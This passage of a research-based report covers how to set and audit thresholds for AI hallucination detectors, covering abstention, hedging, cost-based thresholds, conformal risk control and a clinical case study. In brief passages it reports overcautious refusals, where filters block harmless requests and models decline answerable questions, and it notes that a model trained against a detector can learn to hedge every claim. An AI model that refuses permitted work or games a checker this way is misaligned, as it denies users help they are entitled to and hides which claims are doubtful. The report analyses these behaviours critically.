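The choice of measure matters because Artificial Analysis includes these results in its overall Intelligence Index, weighting accuracy at 10% and avoiding hallucinations at 5%. This weighting can penalise a correct answer. Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gets about 79 right and 12 wrong, and leaves 9 without a full answer. If it answered one of those 9 correctly, its accuracy would rise to 80%, but its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 to 12/20. It would gain 0.10 points on the index for accuracy and lose 0.14 for hallucination. The net score avoids this flaw because a correct answer always adds a point.

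### Questions nobody should answer

Every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer, so a model has reason to abstain only when it doesn't know the answer. Other questions have no good answer, such as a request for a child's drug dose that leaves out the child's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included questions with missing information, false premises or answers that nobody knows. Larger models did little better than smaller ones, and extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. The tested models are now old, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones. The drop in abstention still fits Kalai and colleagues' account, because reasoning training usually rewards a final answer.

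*AbstentionBench* mainly measures the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A model that refused every question would get a perfect score on this measure, so the share of answerable questions that the model declines should be reported too. AA-Omniscience's net score doesn't reward blanket refusal, since a model that refused everything would score zero, but it can't be used to tell whether a model recognizes that a question makes no sense.

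Refusing a request because it is dangerous is different from refusing because of uncertainty. A model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may be able to answer correctly, and better evidence would not make it appropriate to help. A model that declines to give a drug dose because its confidence is low should answer once it has a reliable source. Both kinds of refusal can go too far, as when a safety filter blocks a question about how to "kill" a frozen computer program. If a single refusal rate combines them, developers can't tell from it whether to change the safety rules or improve the model's estimates of whether it can answer correctly.

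### Hedges that carry information

A model that is unsure can also hedge. Kalai and colleagues asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. The real date is in autumn, so "sometime in autumn" would have been a useful answer from a model that knew only that much, but a needlessly vague one from a model that knew the exact date.

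A hedge is useful if it separates doubtful claims from sound ones. Suppose 20 of 100 claims are wrong, and the model hedges 25 claims, including 18 of the wrong ones. A reader can rely on the 75 plain claims, 97% of which are right, and check the others. If the model hedges all 100, the reader can't tell which ones to check. Training against a detector that rarely flags hedged claims can produce this pattern, because the model gains by hedging everything.

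Readers respond to hedges. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a simulated AI search engine. When the AI's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could be due to chance.

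How well a model's wording matches its real confidence also matters. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the models' confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

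Constant hedging should have the opposite effect, since readers can no longer use the wording to tell which claims are more doubtful. The experiments on unreliable alarms suggest that many readers would come to discount the hedges, including those that mark real doubt. Other readers might trust the hedges and spend time checking sound claims.

### Is more abstention worth its cost?

The best argument for more abstention is that it can prevent many wrong answers while losing very few right ones. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about Kalai and colleagues' paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of questions and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. Per 100 questions, it gave 2 fewer right answers and 49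 fewer wrong ones. A ranking by accuracy alone would put o4-mini first, which is why Kalai and colleagues want to change the main benchmarks instead of adding more hallucination tests.

Wei Xing, a machine learning researcher at the University of Sheffield, predicted in *The Conversation* in September 2025 that users would quickly abandon a chatbot that said "I don't know" to even 30% of their questions. But everyday questions are much easier than those in SimpleQA or AA-Omniscience, so the same model would abstain on fewer of them. Still, users who leave may switch to a less cautious chatbot and end up with more errors. Artificial Analysis (2025) accepts that uncertain attempts are useful in some work, such as coding, where a programmer can run the code to see whether it works.

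Much of the disagreement depends on how well a model can tell what it knows. Between the two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, one right answer is lost for about every 25 errors avoided. Between GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, slightly more than one is lost for each error avoided. These comparisons are between different models, so abstention explains only part of each gap, but a developer can measure how many right answers abstention loses by making a model answer the questions it declined and counting how many it gets right. If most of those answers are wrong, users lose very little when the model abstains. If most are right, the developer could have the model give its tentative answer with a clear warning, at least where the user can easily check it.

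## How to set a threshold from costs, review capacity and error limits

A confidence target is the minimum confidence a model needs before it answers. A similar calculation gives the probability of error at which a detector should flag an answer.

### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

Suppose a detector gives a claim a probability p of being wrong, and the probability is calibrated, so that about one in ten of the claims scored 0.1 really is wrong. If the detector flags the claim, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − p, and a false alarm costs C_false. If it passes the claim, the chance of a miss is p, and a miss costs C_miss. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general principle, which is to make whichever decision has the lower expected cost. Flagging costs less when (1 − p) × C_false is smaller than p × C_miss, which rearranges to

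p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is a 0.1 probability that the claim is wrong, so the detector should flag some claims that are almost 90% likely to be right. A threshold of 0.5 makes sense only if the two mistakes are equally harmful.

The threshold depends only on how harmful a missed error is relative to a false alarm, so nobody has to put a price on a patient's health. A developer can instead ask users how many false alarms they would accept to catch one error. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often use a threshold of 10% for choosing more extensive surgery, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one.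 But clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, which means accepting up to 19 unnecessary operations per necessary one at the lowest threshold and up to 1.5 at the highest. A developer who asks several doctors or lawyers about false alarms should expect a similar spread.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer the relative harm of false alarms and misses from a threshold. If HaluGate's default threshold of 0.8 applied to a true probability, it would imply that a false alarm is four times as harmful as a miss, a ratio few hospitals would choose deliberately. However, vLLM presents the setting only as a way to balance precision and recall, and the score may not be a probability.

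### When a reviewer acts on the flag

A flag prevents harm only if someone fixes the error. Let L be the loss from an uncorrected error, q the chance that review fixes it, r the cost of a review and d the expected damage to a correct claim that gets a flag. Passing the claim costs pL on average. Flagging it costs r for the review, plus (1 − p)d for possible damage, plus p(1 − q)L for errors that the reviewer fails to fix. Flagging is cheaper when

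p > (r + d) / (qL + d)

This is the basic rule with more realistic costs. A false alarm costs r + d, and a miss costs only qL − r, the amount a flag would have saved.

Suppose costs are measured in reviews, so r = 1, and that L = 100 and d = 4. A d of 4 could mean that reviewers introduce errors into 4% of the correct claims they check. If reviewers fix 80% of flagged errors (q = 0.8), the threshold is 5/84, or about 0.06. If they fix only 20%, it is 5/24, or about 0.21. If q falls below 0.01, a review costs more than it can save, so no flag is worth raising.

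Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, illustrate the same effect with a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. The drug is worthwhile only for patients whose risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If it prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%. A less effective drug or review is therefore worth using in fewer cases.

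More serious errors justify a lower threshold, but only up to a point, because a reviewer who spoils a correct claim also does more damage when the claim matters more. If d stays at 4% of L and q at 0.8, the threshold is 0.17 for an error that costs 10 and 0.049 for one that costs 1,000. It never falls below 0.048, however much the error costs.

The formula also covers automatic rewriting, where r is close to zero but d can be large. The cardiology system that Masimov and colleagues audited repaired 38 of 59 true hallucinations and ruined 15 of 75 correct claims it had wrongly flagged. If a new error is as harmful as an old one, these figures give q = 0.64, d = 20 and a threshold of about 0.24. That is four times the threshold for the attentive reviewer. Of the claims flagged in only one of the system's four search set-ups, 26% were true hallucinations, which is just above the threshold,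 so rewriting those claims was barely worthwhile.

### How alert fatigue changes the calculation

The formula treats q as fixed, but the hospital studies of alert fatigue suggest that q may fall as the number of flags grows. In the earlier example of 10,000 sentences from clinical notes, 147 contain a hallucination. A strict threshold flags 60% of those 147 sentences and 1% of the correct ones, while a loose threshold flags 90% and 5%.

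| | Strict | Loose, same attention | Loose, half the attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that review fixes a flagged error (q) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| True flags | 88 | 132 | 132 |
| False alarms | 99 | 493 | 493 |
| Errors fixed | 70 | 106 | 53 |
| Net saving, in reviews | 6,457 | 7,963 | 2,683 |

If reviewers' attention stays the same, the loose threshold is better, because about 10% of its extra flags are correct and the break-even point is 6%. But if the extra flags halve reviewers' attention, they fix 17 fewer errors even though the detector finds 44 more. The strict threshold saves more when q under the loose one falls below about 0.69.

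A false alarm can therefore do more harm than wasting the time it takes to dismiss. If each additional false alarm lowers q by 0.0001 and 132 true flags are waiting, each one loses 1.3 units of value, which is more than the cost of a review.

Developers should measure q at several flag volumes and compare the net savings, because q can change with the number of flags. Suppose reviewers under a heavy load fix only 20% of flagged errors, so the developer raises the threshold to 0.21. With fewer flags to check, reviewers might fix 60%, and the formula would then give a threshold of 0.08. Raising q directly also helps, for example by showing the source passage beside each flag.

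### Turning scores into probabilities

These thresholds apply to probabilities, but many detectors produce scores that only rank claims. A developer can use labelled examples to fit a curve that converts the scores into probabilities of error. *HALT-RAG* (Goswami and Kurra, 2025) did this for a detector built from two entailment models. On the HaluEval benchmark, the detector's probabilities differed from the observed error rates by an average of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the task.

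However, their published scores imply that half of the benchmark's items were hallucinated, so the probabilities would be far too high for clinical notes. The odds of an error are 1 to 1 in the benchmark and about 1 to 67 in the notes. If errors receive similar scores in both settings, and so do correct sentences, the developer should divide the odds implied by each score by 67. A claim scored 0.5 then has a 1.5% chance of being wrong, and a claim needs a score of about 0.81 to reach the break-even point of 0.06. The assumption is doubtful for text this different, so using local examples is safer than applying this correction.

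Another option is to skip the conversion and choose the threshold with the lowest total cost on labelled local examples. In Van Calster and colleagues' analysis of ADNEX, weighting misses nine times as heavily as false alarms gave a threshold of 10% by the formula, but 6% had the lowest total cost in their data. The two differed because the model had underestimated the risk, and there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. Searching for the threshold this way corrects for miscalibration automatically, but it needs enough labelled errors to avoid choosing one that happened to work well on a small sample.

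### What F1, precision and recall targets assume

Researchers often choose the threshold that maximises F1, a combination of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

F1 doesn't account for how harmful each type of error is, but maximising it still implies a ratio between the two harms. A theorem in *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* (2019) implies that the best threshold is half the highest F1 the detector can reach. With a best F1 of 0.8, the threshold is 0.4, which treats a miss as 1.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. With a best F1 of 0.2, the threshold is 0.1, which treats a miss as nine times as harmful. The implied ratio therefore changes with the quality of the detector, even when the actual harms stay the same. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that if a detector gives every item the same score, maximising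 F1 means flagging everything.

Choosing a threshold by F1 can also produce too few flags. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of error flags on medical summaries, aimed for at most 15% of documents to contain an unflagged hallucination, but F1-based thresholds exceeded that limit in 9 of 15 tests. Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 performance measures, and F1 was the only one that failed both of their requirements. A model with wrong probabilities can score higher on F1 than one with the right ones, and F1 mixes accuracy with usefulness without properly accounting for costs.

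A minimum precision protects reviewers from too many false alarms, but it applies to the average across all flags, while the right threshold depends on whether the last flags added are worth checking. Suppose 90 of a detector's first 100 flags are right, but only 2 of the next 50. Overall precision is 61%, so all 150 flags would pass a 60% minimum, even though only 4% of the last 50 are right, which is below the break-even point of 6%. A 70% minimum could also rule out a batch of flags that are right 40% of the time and well worth checking.

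Goswami and Kurra maximised F1 subject to a precision of at least 70%. For summaries this gave a threshold of 0.377, close to half the F1 of 0.776. For dialogue it gave 0.421, clearly more than half the F1 of 0.739, probably because the precision requirement raised the threshold. Whether a detector can meet that requirement also depends on the error rate, which is high in the benchmark. On the summaries, the detector caught 85% of errors and flagged 34% of correct items. At the same rates, its precision would be about 4% on the clinical notes, where errors are much rarer.

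A hospital might reasonably set a minimum recall for safety, such as catching 90% of errors, but the number of false alarms would depend on the detector and on how common errors are. If the last few errors look just like correct text, reaching 90% may mean flagging most of the document. Van Calster and colleagues argue that such a minimum has no basis in decision theory. A recall target is still useful when a regulator or contract requires one, provided the developer also reports how many flags are needed to meet it.

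### A fixed number of reviews a day

A team that can check 100 claims a day can simply check the 100 highest-scoring ones. This rule makes sense when capacity really is fixed, and it doesn't require calibrated scores if all errors are equally serious. If they aren't, the team should rank claims by the expected saving from a review:

p(qL + d) − (r + d)

Suppose a drug dose has a 10% chance of being wrong, with a loss of 1,000 units if it is, and a loosely chosen adjective has a 60% chance of being wrong, with a loss of 10 units. If d is 4% of L and q is 0.8, checking the dose reduces the average loss by 43 units, while checking the adjective reduces it by less than 4.

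The chance that the last claim checked each day is wrong also indicates whether the team is the right size. In the example with L = 100, if that chance is 20%, reviewing one more similar claim would save about 12 units after the cost of the review, so more reviewers would probably save more than they cost. If the chance is only 2%, the review loses about 3 units, and the team should have stopped earlier. A sensible policy treats capacity as a maximum and leaves claims below the cost-based threshold unchecked, even on quiet days.

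### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin proposed a way to compare models by their consequences in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They start from the threshold probability t at which a patient would choose treatment, because it reveals how the patient weighs a false alarm against a miss. For a detector, the formula is

net benefit = (true flags − false alarms × t/(1 − t)) / all items checked

The factor t/(1 − t) converts false alarms into an equivalent number of true flags, much as an exchange rate converts currencies. Net benefit also allows a comparison with flagging nothing and with flagging everything, which here means having a person check every sentence. For the 10,000 clinical sentences, the results are:

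| Net benefit per 10,000 sentences | Attentive reviewer (t = 0.06) | Inattentive reviewer (t = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Strict threshold | 82 | 62 |
| Loose threshold | 101 | 2 |
| Flag everything | −477 | −2,446 |

The 82 means the strict threshold is as useful as a detector that found 82 errors and raised no false alarms. If the reviewer is inattentive, the loose threshold is almost useless, although it still catches 90% of the errors.

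A decision curve repeats this calculation at every plausible t, with the detector flagging whatever scores above t. People who disagree about costs can then see whether their disagreement affects the choice. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a model for deciding which men need a prostate biopsy. At a threshold of 10%, using the model was equivalent to avoiding about 40 biopsies per 100 men without missing a serious cancer. Only doctors with a threshold below 2% or 3% would have done better to order a biopsy for everyone.

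Poor calibration can make a detector worse than no detector. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by 10 leaves AUROC unchanged, but a patient with a 40% risk would hear that it was 4% and might refuse a biopsy.

### Limiting misses with conformal risk control

Sometimes nobody can agree on costs, but a hospital can say how many missed errors it would tolerate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe a method that turns such a limit into a threshold. It generalises the statistics behind Mohri and Hashimoto's method for deleting claims. Bedi and colleagues use it to flag sentences while leaving the text intact, in the following steps:

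1. Choose the tolerated risk, α. For example, at most 15% of documents may contain a hallucinated sentence that the detector did not flag.
2. Collect n documents like those the detector will check, and label every hallucinated sentence in them.
3. Score every sentence. Bedi and colleagues ask a model five times whether the source supports a sentence, count each answer as 1, 0.5 or 0, and take the average. Low scores are suspicious.
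4. For each possible threshold, give a document a loss of 1 if any hallucinated sentence goes unflagged and 0 otherwise. The average of these losses is R.
5. Keep the thresholds for which n/(n + 1) × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α, and use the one that raises the fewest flags.

The bound is the same as (failed documents + 1)/(n + 1). The extra 1 treats the next document as if it were certain to fail, which allows for the small size of the sample. Suppose a hospital labels 99 documents and gets these results:

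| Flag sentences with support at or below | Documents with a missed error | Bound | Flags per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 24 | 25% | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 18% | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 14 | 15% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 10% | 4.0 |

With a 15% limit, the hospital would choose a threshold of 0.6. Compared with 0.5, this adds about 50 flags and prevents missed errors in three documents, or one document for every 17 flags. If each of those documents contains one error, this rate is almost exactly the break-even rate of 0.06. A 10% limit would require another 149 flags to prevent missed errors in five more documents, or one for every 30 flags. A hospital that insists on 10% is implicitly assigning a higher cost to missed errors than in the cost example.

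Stricter limits also need more labelled documents. With fewer than 99, the only way to meet a 1% limit is to flag everything, because the extra 1 alone puts the error rate above 1%.

The guarantee limits misses but not false alarms. A detector that flags every sentence satisfies any limit, and one weak model in Bedi and colleagues' tests met the target only by doing this. A detector that flags nothing can also meet a limit, because a document without errors counts as a success. If the 191 hallucinated sentences in Asgari and colleagues' 450 clinical notes were grouped three to a note, only about 14% of notes would contain any, and a detector that flagged nothing would meet a 15% limit. A hospital should therefore find out how many of its documents contain errors before it chooses α.

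The original method requires a loss that never rises as the detector flags more, so a developer can't simply replace the count of misses with the total cost of misses and false alarms. Total cost rises once the extra flags are mostly false, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the guarantee can then fail almost completely. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the theory to such losses. Its guarantee depends on how stable the choice of threshold is, meaning how much the risk changes when one document is added to or removed from the labelled set.

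The guarantee is also an average, so a detector could meet a 15% limit overall with a miss rate of 5% for short letters and 40% for long discharge summaries. The guarantee covers only errors that the labellers would recognise.

Most importantly, the new documents must resemble the labelled ones. Longer documents, for example, give the detector more chances to miss an error. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a weaker limit that holds when the documents change, but it loosens quickly. With 99 labelled documents, a shift of one percentage point in the distribution could raise the limit from 15% to 114%, which makes it meaningless. Real shifts may increase misses much less. When Bedi and colleagues set thresholds on short documents and tested them on long ones, misses exceeded the 15% limit in one of five datasets, reaching 17.5%. A developer who knows exactly how the mix of documents has changed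 can reweight the labelled ones, but otherwise has to label new ones.

### Log, warn or block

A detector can use different thresholds for different responses. Logging a score costs almost nothing but fixes nothing, so a developer can log every claim. Warning a reviewer has the costs already described. Suppose that blocking a correct claim costs 40, because the user must look elsewhere, and that blocking a wrong one costs nothing. The expected costs are then 100p for passing a claim, 5 + 16p for warning an attentive reviewer and 40(1 − p) for blocking. The cheapest response depends on p:

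| | Pass and log | Warn | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive reviewer (q = 0.8) | Below 0.06 | 0.06 to 0.63 | Above 0.63 |
| Inattentive reviewer (q = 0.2) | Below 0.21 | 0.21 to 0.30 | Above 0.30 |

Warnings are the best response for a wide range of detector scores if people act on them, but for only a very narrow range if people mostly ignore them. A developer whose users dismiss most warnings should therefore consider either showing many of the claims that now get a warning without one, or blocking them.

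Severity can also guide the choice. An application that uses HaluGate could block contradictions and send unverifiable phrases to a reviewer. If a factual question has no database record to check against, HaluGate marks the answer as unverified instead of silently passing it.

Another option is to withhold the detector's least certain verdicts. When Goswami and Kurra did this for roughly 10% of summaries, precision on the rest rose from 71% to 80%. Someone still has to deal with the summaries left without a verdict, which are likely to be the hardest.

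### A sensitive check followed by a precise one

Another design uses a quick first check to find possible errors and a more careful second check to remove false alarms. Suppose the first catches 95% of the errors in the 10,000 clinical sentences and flags 10% of the correct ones. It passes on 140 true flags and 985 false alarms. If the second check confirms 90% of the true flags and only 10% of the false ones, reviewers receive 126 true flags and 99 false alarms, a precision of 56%. The second check has to examine only about 1,100 sentences.

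The gain is much smaller if both checks make the same mistakes. When Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 recheck flagged claims using the same passages, it confirmed 82% of the true hallucinations but also 48% of the verifier errors. At those rates, reviewers of the clinical notes would get 115 true flags and 474 false alarms, a precision of 20%. A second check with better evidence, such as a longer passage or another search, should remove more false alarms than one that rereads the same text.

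A false alarm at the first stage usually wastes only some computing time, so the first threshold should be low. If the second check costs a hundredth as much as a human review and works as well as in the first example, any claim with more than about a 0.7% chance of being wrong is worth sending to the second check. The threshold for sending a claim straight to a person was 6%.

HaluGate's first stage may be too strict for this purpose. vLLM reports that the token detector alone missed nearly half of all hallucinations, and the later check can't recover them because it can only remove flags. Setting the first stage's threshold below 0.8 would send more candidates to the later check. That check has a default threshold of 0.9, and the filter that decides which requests need checking has a default of 0.6. Changing any of these thresholds affects the whole system's errors and false alarms.

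Developers who want a guaranteed limit on misses must therefore calibrate all stages together. When Bedi and colleagues added an uncalibrated second filter to the calibrated first one in their system's omission detector, the share of missed omissions rose above the 15% limit on all five datasets.

### Auditing a threshold in use

A threshold can stop being suitable without any visible sign, because reviewers normally see only what the detector flags. A regular audit can follow these steps:

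1. Write down the definition of a hallucination, the assumed values of L, q, r and d, and the versions of the model, prompt, detector and sources.
2. Log every score, including those below the threshold, and what the reviewer did with each flag. Let reviewers say whether a dismissed claim was correct, too minor to fix or not checked, since only the first is a false alarm.
3. Draw a random sample of flagged claims and another of unflagged ones. Mix them and give them to experts who can't see the scores or flags.
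4. Estimate precision from the flagged sample and the number of misses from the unflagged one, then combine them to estimate recall.
5. Group the labelled claims by score and compare the predicted and actual error rates. The scores just above the threshold matter most. If the break-even point is 0.06 but only 2% of the claims there are wrong, the threshold is too low.
6. Measure q as the share of true flags that led to a correct repair, and d from the correct claims that reviewers made worse. Compare busy days with quiet ones to see whether attention falls as flags increase.
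7. Recalculate the threshold and use the logged scores to compare its net benefit with those of the old threshold, flagging nothing and flagging everything. Try the new threshold with some of the reviewers first, because old logs can't show how their attention will change.
8. Repeat the audit on a schedule, and whenever the model, prompt, sources or type of document changes.

The sample of unflagged sentences has to be large. In the earlier example of a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate, only 15 errors remained among 8,883 unflagged sentences. A random sample of 300 would probably contain none of them. Finding no errors in 300 sentences shows only that the error rate is probably below 1%, which still allows up to 89 misses and a recall anywhere from 60% to 100%. To bring the upper limit down to 0.1%, the experts would have to check about 3,000 sentences without finding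 an error, which would take more than half a year at 100 a week.

Sampling more heavily just below the threshold can help, since more of the misses are likely to be there. Suppose 883 of the unflagged sentences score just below the threshold, and experts find four errors in a random 300 of them. They also check a random 3,000 of the other 8,000 and find one error. The estimated number of misses is 4 × 883/300 + 1 × 8,000/3,000, or about 14. The detector caught 132 errors, so its recall is about 90%. Experts still need to sample the low-scoring sentences, because a detector can give its lowest scores to errors it cannot recognise.

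## Medicine: checking clinical notes, summaries and answers

Doctors use AI to draft consultation notes, summarise hospital stays and answer clinical questions. An invented drug dose in any of these can injure a patient. But doctors use AI drafts mainly to save time, and they lose some of that time checking each false alarm.

Suppose a family doctor sees 20 patients a day and gets a 29-sentence note for each, as in the earlier example. A detector with a 10% false positive rate would raise about 57 false alarms a day. At the checking speeds described earlier, dismissing them would take from half an hour to more than three hours. At a 1% rate, it would take 3 to 20 minutes.

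### A dose and a job title need different thresholds

Suppose a wrong dose is as bad as 1,000 reviews and a wrong job title in the social history is as bad as 5. With an attentive reviewer, the earlier formula gives a break-even probability of about 0.05 for the dose and 0.29 for the job title. A threshold of 0.05 for the whole note would flag job titles that are 94% likely to be right, while a threshold of 0.29 would let through doses with a one-in-four chance of being wrong.

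Section headings are only a rough guide to harm, since a social history also records alcohol intake, which can make some drugs dangerous. A detector needs to rate how harmful an error in each claim would be. Abridge, which makes an AI scribe (software that drafts a note from a recording of the visit), rates this separately from whether the conversation supports the claim. Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* (2025) treats errors as most severe when they affect treatment and are hard to notice, such as a slightly wrong dose.

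*CuraView* (2026), which describes a detector for discharge summaries, recommends favouring recall when checking doses and precision when doctors review whole documents in limited time. The detector had a recall of 91% and a precision of 76%. It also grades the evidence for each flag, so a hospital could show flags with the top grade immediately and queue those with the next grade. But a flag with strong evidence, like one with high confidence, may still point to a minor error.

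For answers about endoscopy images, Lawal and colleagues also prefer a needless flag to a missed hallucination. They consider errors about polyps more dangerous than misnamed parts of the gut, because doctors act directly on polyp findings. They expect acceptable precision at a threshold that catches 80% of hallucinations. But errors were very common in the answers they tested, so a clinic whose software makes fewer errors should expect lower precision.

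### Sentence flags on five kinds of summary

Bedi and colleagues tested CARE, their system for flagging doubtful sentences, on five summarisation tasks. An open model, Llama-3.3-70B, summarised 123 conversations between doctors and patients and 500 documents of each of four other kinds. OpenAI's GPT-5 labelled each summary sentence as supported by the source or not, and a cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, scored the sentences. The researchers then used conformal risk control to set a threshold at which, on average, no more than 15% of summaries should contain an unflagged hallucination. They set the threshold on 70% of the documents, tested it on the rest and repeated this for 100 random splits.

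CARE flagged 8% to 24% of the sentences and caught 83% to 95% of the labelled hallucinations. The precision figures below are estimates from the other columns.

| Source of the summary | Sentences with a hallucination | Hallucinations caught | Sentences flagged | Estimated precision | Summaries with a missed hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 4.4% | 88% | 13.7% | 28% | 12.2% |
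| Hospital stays | 6.1% | 86% | 13.5% | 39% | 12.5% |
| Chest X-ray findings | 6.6% | 83% | 24.4% | 22% | 5.7% |
| Records for discharge summaries | 8.5% | 95% | 22.6% | 36% | 12.8% |
| Biomedical articles | 4.4% | 86% | 7.7% | 49% | 6.8% |

For hospital stays, for example, 6.1% of sentences contained a hallucination and CARE caught 86% of them, so true flags made up 5.2% of all sentences. CARE flagged 13.5% of all sentences, which gives a precision of about 39%. Across the five tasks, a doctor would see between 1 and 3.5 false alarms for every true flag. A discharge summary would get eight flags on average, about five of them false.

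The X-ray summaries had the lowest precision partly because CARE flagged more than the limit required. It missed a hallucination in only 5.7% of them, far below the 15% limit. Its scores move in steps of 0.1 and many sentences share a score, so the next threshold down presumably exceeded the limit.

These precision figures depend on GPT-5's labels, and even doctors disagree about which sentences are hallucinations. Two clinicians independently checked 228 sentences about hospital stays. One marked 12 as unsupported and the other marked 6, but they agreed on only 4. A detector that flagged exactly the first clinician's 12 sentences would therefore have a precision of 33% by the second clinician's labels. The clinicians agreed more on the conversations, where the same calculation gives 75%. A hospital that measures precision against one doctor's labels could easily mistake a difference of opinion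 for a fault in the detector. CARE did fairly well against the clinicians' own labels, catching 73 of the 83 hallucinations they marked across 46 documents.

One of the conversations is about Louis, who is 58 and has heart failure, and who became breathless while playing tennis on a hot day. CARE flagged 6 of the 33 sentences in his summary. Two were unsupported: advice to monitor his blood pressure and report changes, and a statement that a nurse would come in to go over his medicines. The other four were false alarms, including sentences about a follow-up appointment and the reason for prescribing carvedilol, a heart drug. A doctor could check all six quickly, but neither of the real hallucinations looks very dangerous.

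Under CARE's limit, a missed hallucination about a nurse's visit counts the same as one about a dose. Bedi and colleagues list weighting misses by severity as future work. They describe the 15% limit as a moderate example, not a clinical recommendation, and suggest a lower one where a miss would do serious harm, as in a discharge medication plan.

### What other thresholds would have done

Many developers leave a detector at its default threshold of 0.5. Bedi and colleagues tried this in seven combinations of detector and task, and five exceeded the 15% limit, missing hallucinations in 16% to 20% of summaries. A small change could fix this. On the conversations, calibration increased the share of sentences that GPT-5-mini flagged from 11.7% to 13.7%, or about one extra flag for every two summaries, and reduced the share of summaries with a missed hallucination from 18% to 12%.

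The default threshold of 0.5 can also be too cautious. On X-ray summaries, an entailment model flagged 58% of sentences at that threshold but only 40% after calibration, and it still met the limit. Finding out which way to move the threshold required labelled examples.

Thresholds that maximised F1 did worse, exceeding the limit in 22 of 30 tests, counting omissions as well as hallucinations. With thresholds chosen this way, one detector missed a hallucination in 4% of the discharge summaries and another did so in 71%.

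Calibration can't make a weak detector efficient, though. A hospital may want to run the detector on its own computers to keep patient data private. On the conversations, the local entailment model needed 13 flags per summary to meet the limit, compared with 3.7 for GPT-5-mini, and its precision works out at about 8%. Keeping the data private this way would mean roughly nine extra flags per summary, nearly all of them false alarms.

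A hospital could also meet the limit by withholding every summary with a low score, but this would have rejected 28% to 84% of summaries, depending on the task and the scoring rule. In the worst case, it would have rejected 73% of the summaries that contained no hallucination.

Changing the model that writes the summaries also affects the workload. When Bedi and colleagues replaced Llama with GPT-5 and recalibrated, the share of conversation-summary sentences that CARE flagged rose from 14% to 62%; with Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 38%. Bedi and colleagues suggest that these models write more sentences that the judge rates as only partly supported. Such sentences could be reasonable inferences, in which case a better summarization model would cause more false alarms.

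CARE also looks for omissions by showing doctors source sentences that seem important and missing from the summary. This worked reasonably well on short documents, where doctors would have to review 26% to 29% of the source. For discharge summaries, it picked out 236 of 359 source sentences per patient (66%), which saves little work compared with reading the whole record.

### What clinicians did with the flags

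Bedi and colleagues also ran a small randomised study with three clinicians, all of them co-authors. Each reviewed 25 documents about conversations or hospital stays. They marked important source sentences that were missing from the summary and then edited it. They saw CARE's flags in 37 of the 75 reviews.

With the flags, 79% of the omissions reached the clinicians' attention, compared with 50% without them, but the 79% includes every omission that CARE put on the screen, whether or not the clinician acted on it. The share that clinicians marked themselves rose only from 50% to 60%, which could be due to chance. Clinicians' edits corrected about as many omissions in both groups, according to GPT-5. Reviews took 11.3 minutes with the flags and 11.4 without them.

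A review with CARE showed about 25 omission flags, and most appeared to be false alarms because only 18% were right by GPT-5's labels. The clinicians, however, marked about half of the flagged sentences as important omissions. The flags may have influenced them, but GPT-5's labels also matched only 15% of all the sentences they marked, so the labels were probably much stricter than the clinicians' judgement.

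The results for hallucinations are less encouraging. Clinicians removed or rewrote 56% of hallucinated sentences when they had CARE's flags and 47% when they didn't, but the flags don't seem to explain the improvement. With CARE, clinicians edited 51% of the hallucinations it flagged and 58% of those it missed.

This affects the threshold because the earlier cost formula assumed that unflagged errors stay in the text. Doctors who read the whole summary will fix some errors anyway, so a flag helps only if it leads to a repair they would not otherwise have made. If flags raised the chance of a repair by the 9 percentage points that separated the two groups, the break-even probability in the earlier example would rise from 0.06 to about 0.38. The average CARE flag on a conversation summary would then not be worth checking, and if flags led to no extra repairs, no flag would be worth checking.

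These numbers are very uncertain because the study had only three readers. Omission coverage rose by 14 percentage points for one clinician and 48 for another, and the true difference in review time could be a minute or two either way. The study shows that people can work with about 25 omission flags per document without an obvious loss of time. It doesn't show how doctors outside the research team would respond, or whether false alarms would tire them over months, as research on drug alerts suggests they might. One of the clinicians rewrote most summaries from scratch and relied on the flags less. The flags also came from an earlier version of CARE.

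### False alarms on ordinary medical writing

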